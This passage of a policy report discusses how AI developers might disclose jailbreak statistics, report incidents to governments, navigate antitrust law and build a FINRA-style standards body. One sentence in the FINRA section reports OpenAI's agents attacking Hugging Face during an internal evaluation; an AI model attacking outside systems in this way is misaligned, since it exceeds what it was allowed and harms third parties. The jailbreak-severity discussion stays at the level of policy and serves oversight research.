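A body can publish numbers without revealing techniques or naming companies. The Forum may soon have a way to make such numbers meaningful. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's draft scale, which is open for comments until 21 December. The scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little human effort it needs and how easy it is to find. Together the four scores produce a rating from low to critical. The Forum advises against relying on the scale until it is finished.

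Suppose the Forum used the finished scale to publish these invented figures for one year:

| Rating | Jailbreaks shared | Fixed by every affected member within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 1 |
| High | 11 | 6 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 |
| Low | 40 | 38 |

Outsiders would learn that members share warnings, and that they fixed 65 of 80 jailbreaks (81 per cent) in time but were slow to fix three of the four most dangerous ones. Almost none of this would help an attacker.

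With only six members, readers might still be able to identify a company from small numbers, especially if a newspaper had already reported one of the critical cases. Wider bands and a delay make this harder. In January 2014 the US government allowed internet companies to publish how many national security demands they received, but only in bands, such as 0 to 999, and for some demands only after six months. The companies accepted this as better than disclosing nothing, although readers can't tell three demands from 900 with a band that wide.

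The totals also depend on members supplying honest figures. A company that hides a serious flaw from its rivals will hide it from the Forum's statisticians too, so it is easier to tell from the totals that the body is idle than that a member is dishonest.

### Publishing later

The case for secrecy often weakens with time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act promptly.

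Anthropic's draft severity scale shows why a delay can work for some jailbreaks. Its example is a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been dangerous in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale also gives a jailbreak the lowest score for ease of discovery while a trusted person keeps it confidential, so publishing it early could make it more dangerous.

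A fixed deadline would be wrong for information that stays dangerous. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. A method for making a pathogen more infectious may have no fix. In such cases, a body could release the date, the rating and what members did about the problem, while keeping the method secret indefinitely.

### Letting outsiders look in confidence

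Outside reviewers can check details that a body should never publish. A suitably trained reviewer, with a security clearance if necessary, could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the Forum's records. She would choose a sample of warnings and ask when the sender discovered each problem, when the other members heard about it and what they changed. Her report would give her conclusions without the technical details.

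Like civil-society representatives, such a reviewer should not depend on the companies for her appointment or pay. The Global Network Initiative's experience suggests that if the companies can withhold documents, she should be free to say which subjects the withheld documents covered. Members should be allowed to remove dangerous details from her report but not criticism, and a third party should settle disputes over whether a passage is dangerous detail or criticism.

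The Forum's agreement does not seem to allow an outsider to check the exchange at present, because none of the nine permitted uses that the Forum lists covers such a check. Members would have to add a tenth use, which should be easier than opening the exchange to the public.

### Alerting a public authority

Reviewers usually become involved after an event, but some dangers need immediate government action. The nuclear Institute could turn to the regulator when an operator ignored it. An AI body could have a similar duty to alert a public authority if a member knew about a severe danger and failed to act.

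The Forum's warning that such duties discourage sharing is strongest if the duty begins only when a company shares. Suppose reporting an incident to the authorities does a company 5 units of harm, through lost business and legal trouble, and telling fellow members brings it help worth 2 units. If telling members creates the duty to report, the company ends up 3 units worse off by sharing, so it will keep quiet. If the law requires a report either way, an honest company takes the 5 units of harm regardless and gains 2 by sharing.

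A company willing to break the law might still keep quiet, because every rival it told could become a witness. A government can reduce that fear by treating early disclosure leniently. In American aviation, pilots send confidential accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

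*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It treats the choice between a regulator and another government agency as one of the main decisions in a reporting system, and considers how voluntary channels can work alongside compulsory reporting above a threshold. The earlier *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report risks to government and to one another, partly so that each can update its own safety policies.

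Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that leaves out companies' names. This duty to report applies whether or not a company has told its rivals, so the law mostly avoids the problem the Forum describes.

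Companies also worry about what happens to information they volunteer. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to agencies. Public Citizen sued for reports that the nuclear Institute had given its regulator in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep the reports secret, because the Institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public. The ruling protected candour, but it left the public without information that the regulator had.

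Companies already alert governments when they choose, without agreed rules. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. According to Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, researchers at Amazon, a fellow Forum member, found a possible jailbreak and reportedly told Anthropic first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies then called senior US officials, and that the model was offline by Friday night, three days after its release. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone used the Forum's channel.

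The calls protected the public if the danger was severe. If it was minor, competitors had helped to remove a rival's product, and other developers may now hesitate to discuss their own weaknesses. There was no shared scale for judging the severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company began developing one afterwards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A body could use such a scale to decide how severe a danger must be to warrant alerting the government, and could do so before members know whose model is involved.

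## What does competition law let rival companies agree on?

American competition (antitrust) law leaves rival AI developers fairly free to write tests together and warn one another about dangers. They are much less free to agree on when to release a model, and an agreement to slow down could be illegal however good the motive. No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so lawyers have to infer the limits from older cases about engineers, boilers and electrical wiring.

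### Why a safety agreement can be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Suppose two developers plan to release better models in March and June. If one delays on its own to do more testing, its customers can switch to the other. If both agree to wait until September, neither loses customers to its rival, and all customers have to wait for a better model. A safety agreement can also shut out a competitor, for instance by requiring a test that only the largest companies can afford.

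Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat an agreed pause this way, because it is in form a promise among rivals to stop developing and selling products.

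Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A company can still argue that an agreement gives customers a better product, but not that its industry is too dangerous for competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

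Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a court found that an unlawful delay cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, their loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. The plaintiffs would have trouble proving what the delayed model would have been worth, but a company's lawyers may still want to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

### From a shared test to an agreed slowdown

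The table runs from the safest kind of agreement to the riskiest.

| Agreement | Main legal danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | The test favours its authors' products, or rivals cannot get it | Publish the test; let each company decide how to act on its score |
| Shared incident list | Members learn one another's launch plans, costs or customers | Share only technical details of faults and attacks |
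| Common release threshold | Companies delay products together, or keep out a smaller rival | Let a balanced body write the threshold; keep compliance voluntary |
| Agreed slowdown | The agreement itself limits output | Ask legislators to require the slowdown |

OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a contract that carries a fairly low risk of breaching competition law. Fladgate reports that each would probe the other's commercial models for weaknesses and promise not to keep the other's data. Since these models are already on sale, the testers would learn little about launch plans. Elon Musk's proposal that developers test one another's models before release would be riskier, because a tester would see a rival's next product.

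Incident lists have a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, said companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but says it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

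A release threshold can be a problem under competition law, depending on what developers agree to. If a body publishes the level of biological skill at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and each developer decides what to do, the threshold works like an ordinary standard. But if six developers promise one another to hold back any model above that level, they have agreed to limit output, at least for some products.

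Felstead applies the same distinction to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it, and others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself and high if they sign a joint agreement. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another's product. Companies can trust a pause only if they commit to it, check one another and punish defectors, and each of these would help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

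### Two cases on private standards bodies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most US states had written into law. A small company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and in 1971 it won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee in charge of the part of the code covering these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a short delay before cutting the fuel, like Hydrolevel's.

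ASME's staff secretary passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. The reply went out on ASME stationery over the secretary's signature, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three. ASME had gained nothing and had not approved the scheme, but the two volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for ASME.

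ASME's paid staff did not prevent this. The secretary could have prevented it by asking who had written the letter, or by sending it to someone with no stake in the answer. An AI body faces the same danger if a member's engineer drafts its opinion on a rival's safeguards. Its staff need enough technical knowledge to question the draft, and permission to take the case away from the engineer.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt. An expert panel had supported approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings, and the association's members were due to vote on the proposal in 1980. Makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Some of the recruits worked in divisions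 that sold no electrical products, and one was a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied had broken none of the association's rules. It also argued that it was in effect lobbying, since governments would adopt the code. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby governments together, but the Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument by seven votes to two. A company that has a financial interest in a standard and helps to decide it in a private association can be liable for the standard's own effect on the market. Allied could still argue its case with evidence.

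A body therefore can't rely on members obeying its voting rules if those rules allow packing. It could give each corporate group one vote, require members to have belonged for several months before they can vote, and make them disclose any other members whose fees they pay. These rules would stop a developer from paying twenty start-ups to join a working group the week before a decision, but they wouldn't help with a board like the Frontier Model Forum's, where the six companies with a financial interest hold every seat.

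### What balance means in law

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the risk for standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the two antitrust agencies in time, it owes a successful plaintiff only the actual loss instead of three times as much. In the earlier example, it would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The Act does not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market.

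To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act sets no numerical test for balance. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, has a traditional benchmark for safety standards, under which no interest group should hold more than a third of the votes. A body with six AI developers voting would then need at least 12 other voters. These could all be banks, insurers and testing firms, so a body could meet the benchmark without anyone from civil society.

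The lower damages protect the body but not the companies that take part and stand to gain from the standard. They also protect the body's own full-time employees, which gives a standards body a legal reason to hire a secretariat. The 2004 Act amended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which also covers joint research, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says this law offers only partial protection to companies that slow development together.

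The European Union asks for similar procedures. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if consumers get a fair share of benefits that the companies could not have achieved otherwise. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it valued the environmental benefits at more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

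In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any developer is free to exceed.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, replied sceptically about "moat digging", saying this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also opposed letting a few companies with shared commercial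 interests write the rules behind a waiver.

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about the law. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An OpenAI spokesperson separately confirmed the three companies' talks to CNBC, but not Lehane's view of the law, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

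Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, took a position closer to Lehane's. He said that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer could have a meeting but none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

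A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to NDTV Profit. The antitrust experts who responded to questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its respondents or count their answers, so the report is more a collection of arguments than a survey.

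Lehane is probably right about tests and warnings, since current and former enforcers say much the same. His claim is much weaker if "coordinate" includes agreeing on the pace of development, for the reasons Felstead gives. An agency could not solve that problem by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other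 executives' replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to something. Rivals may praise the same idea in public and then each decide alone how fast to work. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could arbitrate its part of the dispute.

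Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring developers to stop at a specified level of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. The Defense Production Act may already offer a partial alternative. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to produce less of something.

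### How the law shapes a body's design

A body can lower its legal risk with a narrow agenda that members receive in advance. "Jailbreaks found since March" is a safe item, but "plans for the autumn" could lead members to discuss launches. A competition lawyer at the meeting can interrupt an engineer who starts to explain that a fault will delay her company's next model until November, but cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. Caution about competition law may be one more reason why the Forum's papers tend to describe common practice rather than set stricter requirements.

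Staff can collect sensitive facts from each member and pass on only what the others need for safety. But if staff ask six developers for their release dates and then tell each one that nobody will launch before March, a court could find that the developers had an agreement, even though they never spoke to one another.

Rival companies take less legal risk when they share totals than when they share individual figures. Federal guidelines for health care, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, protected certain surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of the total. A survey of six AI developers' spending on computing would probably fail the last condition, because the largest developers spend so much more than the others.

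Entry rules matter most when members get something a rival needs. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that let newspapers in a news-gathering cooperative obstruct the admission of their local competitors. An AI body that shares warnings about dangerous jailbreaks only with its members could face a similar complaint from an excluded developer. The body could defend a refusal more easily if it published measurable criteria, let staff apply them and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the industry. The Forum requires a safety record but has published no threshold for it, which makes a refusal harder to defend.

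The body can still set strict security conditions, for example by refusing to send a jailbreak to a company that cannot keep it secure, as long as current members meet the same conditions. It can also justify an expulsion more easily if the member broke a published rule and had a hearing than if competitors voted it out without explanation.

The legally safest way to handle release decisions is for each developer to make its own commitment, separate from any agreement with rivals. The body's staff or independent testers could rate a model's danger, and each developer could independently choose to announce the rating at which it would withhold a model. A developer could later abandon this policy without breaking a contract, but customers could write the same threshold into their purchasing contracts.

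## Would a body modelled on the US brokerage regulator work for AI?

American stockbrokers accept inspections and fines from a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), because federal law requires nearly all of them to join it before trading for the public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, but no law would require a developer to join. The new body could copy FINRA's board and funding, but not its power to make members comply.

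### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation formed in 2007 when the main association of securities dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers. It has a staff of about 4,000 and a budget of more than $1 billion a year, most of which comes from fees paid by those firms.

FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board approves it, but the rule normally takes effect only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has published it for comment and approved it. FINRA's inspectors visit firms and read their records, and they visit more often if a firm looks risky. If they find a violation, the firm can settle or go before a hearing panel. It can appeal the panel's decision to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood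 settled for a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers, over faults that included system failures and misleading information.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, so the largest firms cannot take them all. A public governor must have no material business relationship with the industry. This rule excludes obvious conflicts of interest but does not ensure that anyone on the board represents investors, since public governors can be retired officials rather than consumer advocates.

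Membership was voluntary when FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939, but members could refuse outside dealers the discounts they gave one another. Congress closed the last way of avoiding membership in 1983. Membership therefore took 44 years to become compulsory, even though it brought a commercial advantage from the start.

### FINRA's record and the charge of capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have complained that it does little about problem brokers at major firms. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not use its power to label high-risk firms "restricted" in the label's first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved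 it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it based its count on public records.

The most telling criticism comes from Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that the fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. The arithmetic of voluntary clubs shows how this can happen even when membership is compulsory. Suppose compliance costs a firm 6 and losing its membership would close a business worth 200. Even with no fine, a 3 per cent chance of being caught and expelled is enough to make it comply. But if the firm is confident that FINRA would never expel a company of its size, only the fine deters it. If the fine is 5, it saves money by cheating even if FINRA catches it every time. An AI body with only three founders would find it even harder to expel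 one of them.

Other evidence on FINRA is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those dismissed were working in the industry again within a year, so FINRA evidently did not keep them out. But this research was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free database, and no AI body publishes anything similar about its members.

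FINRA missed Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars. A committee of its board found in 2009 that staff had received several warnings years earlier but had held back, partly because they were unsure whether the certificates Stanford sold were securities and therefore under FINRA's authority. An AI body that tested models only before release could have a similar gap, because models can also cause harm during a developer's internal work, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Government control doesn't guarantee competence either, since the SEC, a public agency, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated tips.

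Nobody can say how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because nearly every broker has to belong, which leaves no comparable group of non-members, and the SEC polices the same firms. The record supports the modest claim that a private body with legal backing can inspect thousands of companies and punish many of them, though its penalties at the top may be too light.

### The proposals of 2026

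Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a federally supervised body for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's proposed a body called "FARO", structured like FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for a federally supervised standards body funded mostly by the industry. He told Axios that he wanted it working by the end of the year.

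These proposals appeared while the government was restricting AI developers case by case. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A developer facing such restrictions might well prefer a permanent body with published rules, even if those rules were strict.

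Hassabis wanted developers to submit their models voluntarily at first. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, working with government laboratories when national security was at stake. Once the tests had proved effective, they would become mandatory before a model could be distributed in the United States. Kahn describes the testing period as at least 30 days before release, while *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes it as up to 30 days. Kahn's version would guarantee testers 30 days, but under the other they could not delay a release beyond that. Hassabis also wanted independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on the board.

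Thomas proposes compulsory membership for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Only a handful of models now exceed that level. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

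The supervisor could also order the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the body's response was inadequate. This power would address a weakness of most industry bodies, which have no reason to write a second set of rules once the first has satisfied their critics. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests frontier models. He accepts that the president would control the supervisor, since presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the private board for independence.

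Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost $100 million, more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. He proposes funding this with a levy on companies that sell computing power. If their sales came to $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 per cent would be enough. With this funding, no single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fee.

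Nguyen and colleagues prefer a stricter separation of funding. They compare developers paying for their own evaluation with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They think a public majority on the board is not enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. In their design, industry money would pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral money would pay for the specifications that define a safe model, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Without guaranteed access, even a board with no conflicts of interest can judge only what a company chooses to show it. Companies would therefore have to commit funding and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally.

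Two of their objections concern AI itself rather than the form of the body. A FINRA inspector can compare a firm's capital with a required figure, but there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. A body with early access to every frontier model would also attract spies, because its inspections, unlike FINRA's, could uncover military secrets. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. That is sensible for models that change every few weeks, but it risks repeating the weakness of the chemical industry's audits.

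### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A federally supervised body seemed possible for a few weeks. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for a body that would report to the SEC. A draft executive order then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

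The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information reported the plan to go ahead without government oversight. Almost everything known about the plan comes from that report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

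As 李 summarises the report, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should keep promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that the federal Center had the resources for the job, but nobody had settled how the Center and the Authority would divide the work.

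The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included former officials from both parties:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the testing organisation METR
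- Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal Center

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 adds that the companies had not yet formally contacted some of the people on the list. Barnes and Christiano, the two candidates for scientific adviser, know how to test models, but each would bring a conflict of interest. Barnes's organisation, METR, could seek certification from the Authority, and Christiano would advise on rules for a company whose foundation he helps to govern. They could deal with these conflicts by giving up their other posts.

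The founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. As of 4 December 2026, none of them appeared to have publicly announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members, so a news aggregator's claim that the Authority had formally launched is unconfirmed. Hassabis, whose July essay started the companies' discussions, stepped down in August from running Google's AI work and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

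### Which of FINRA's powers depend on the state

The table compares FINRA with the Authority as press reports described it. The last column shows whether a private body could reproduce FINRA's arrangement without the government.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned Authority | Possible without the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Three founders; wider membership undecided | No |
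| Funding | Mostly member fees | Undisclosed | Yes, but members could leave to avoid fees |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC approves them | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Only on companies that agree to them |
| Inspection | Staff examine firms' records | Supports outside testing; own testing undecided | Yes, if members sign a contract |
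| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the trade | Not set out | Fines by contract; expulsion from the body only |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Undisclosed | Internal appeals or arbitration |
| Supervisor | SEC | None | No |

FINRA's power to fine firms also depends on federal law. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine from a brokerage it had already expelled. Firms that want to stay in business pay because FINRA can suspend them if they don't, and a suspended firm cannot trade for the public. By contrast, a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its model.

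The rules also depend on government supervision for their legal force. American courts do not let a private body make law on its own, which is why the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules. In 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. So when the three AI companies lost federal oversight, they also lost the possibility of binding a developer that had not agreed to the rules.

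AI developers could use a binding contract like the Bangladesh Accord in place of some of the brokerage regulator's legal authority. But the contract would bind only the developers that signed it, and the antitrust risk would grow if it required them to delay releases together.

The government could also provide partial backing without a new statute. Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that meet the resulting standards. Developers with large government contracts would have a strong reason to join. This incentive would be weaker for companies that earn their money from advertising or give their models away.

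The structure of FINRA's board would be the easiest part to copy. Press accounts of the Authority do not mention a public majority or seats for civil society, but the founders could include both in its first statutes. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest groups and for allied governments, since officials in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust an American body funded by American companies. If a company refused to comply, independent governors could make the refusal public but could not force it to comply.

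### Supporters, Meta and the critics of self-policing

Many technology executives welcomed Hassabis's version. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, usually opposes regulation but thought it better than direct government control. Thomas gives a more practical reason for choosing a private body. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, but it has repeatedly allowed supervised private bodies to set their own pay and collect fees from an industry.

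This support was for a body under federal supervision and may not extend to one without it, though Sacks might prefer that. Supporters who valued the eventual move to compulsory testing have lost the main benefit they were offered.

Meta rejects industry-wide coordination. ETV Bharat reports that the company wants no single public or private organisation to govern AI, and thinks each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang also calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. A developer does know its own systems best, and if one body wrote a bad standard, every member would repeat the mistake. But the argument holds only where the developer suffers the consequences of its own failures, and it mostly would not if a stranger used its model in an attack.

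Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and shares safety information there, so it seems to object to common rules more than to cooperation. 李 reports that the Authority did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, although it might do so later if their models became capable enough. The first standards would therefore apply mainly to the companies that wrote them, which is fairer to outsiders but leaves a large gap in coverage.

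Smaller companies worry about the later stage. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, though he agreed that AI needs guardrails. A body that decides which models count as frontier models could impose expensive tests on a rival just as it began to catch up. Elected seats for small developers, as at FINRA, would help a little, but it would help more to have a public agency set the threshold for frontier models.

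Other critics think that companies should not police themselves, however the body is set up. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing models with advanced hacking abilities. A month earlier, more than 20 countries and the European Union had called for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

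Bengio, responding to Hassabis, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary membership but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory, along with independent audits. FINRA's history supports his position. The three founders could publish the date by which they want Congress to require membership and lobby for that requirement. If they did, it would be hard to argue that they only want to keep regulation away.

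### Competing private regulators

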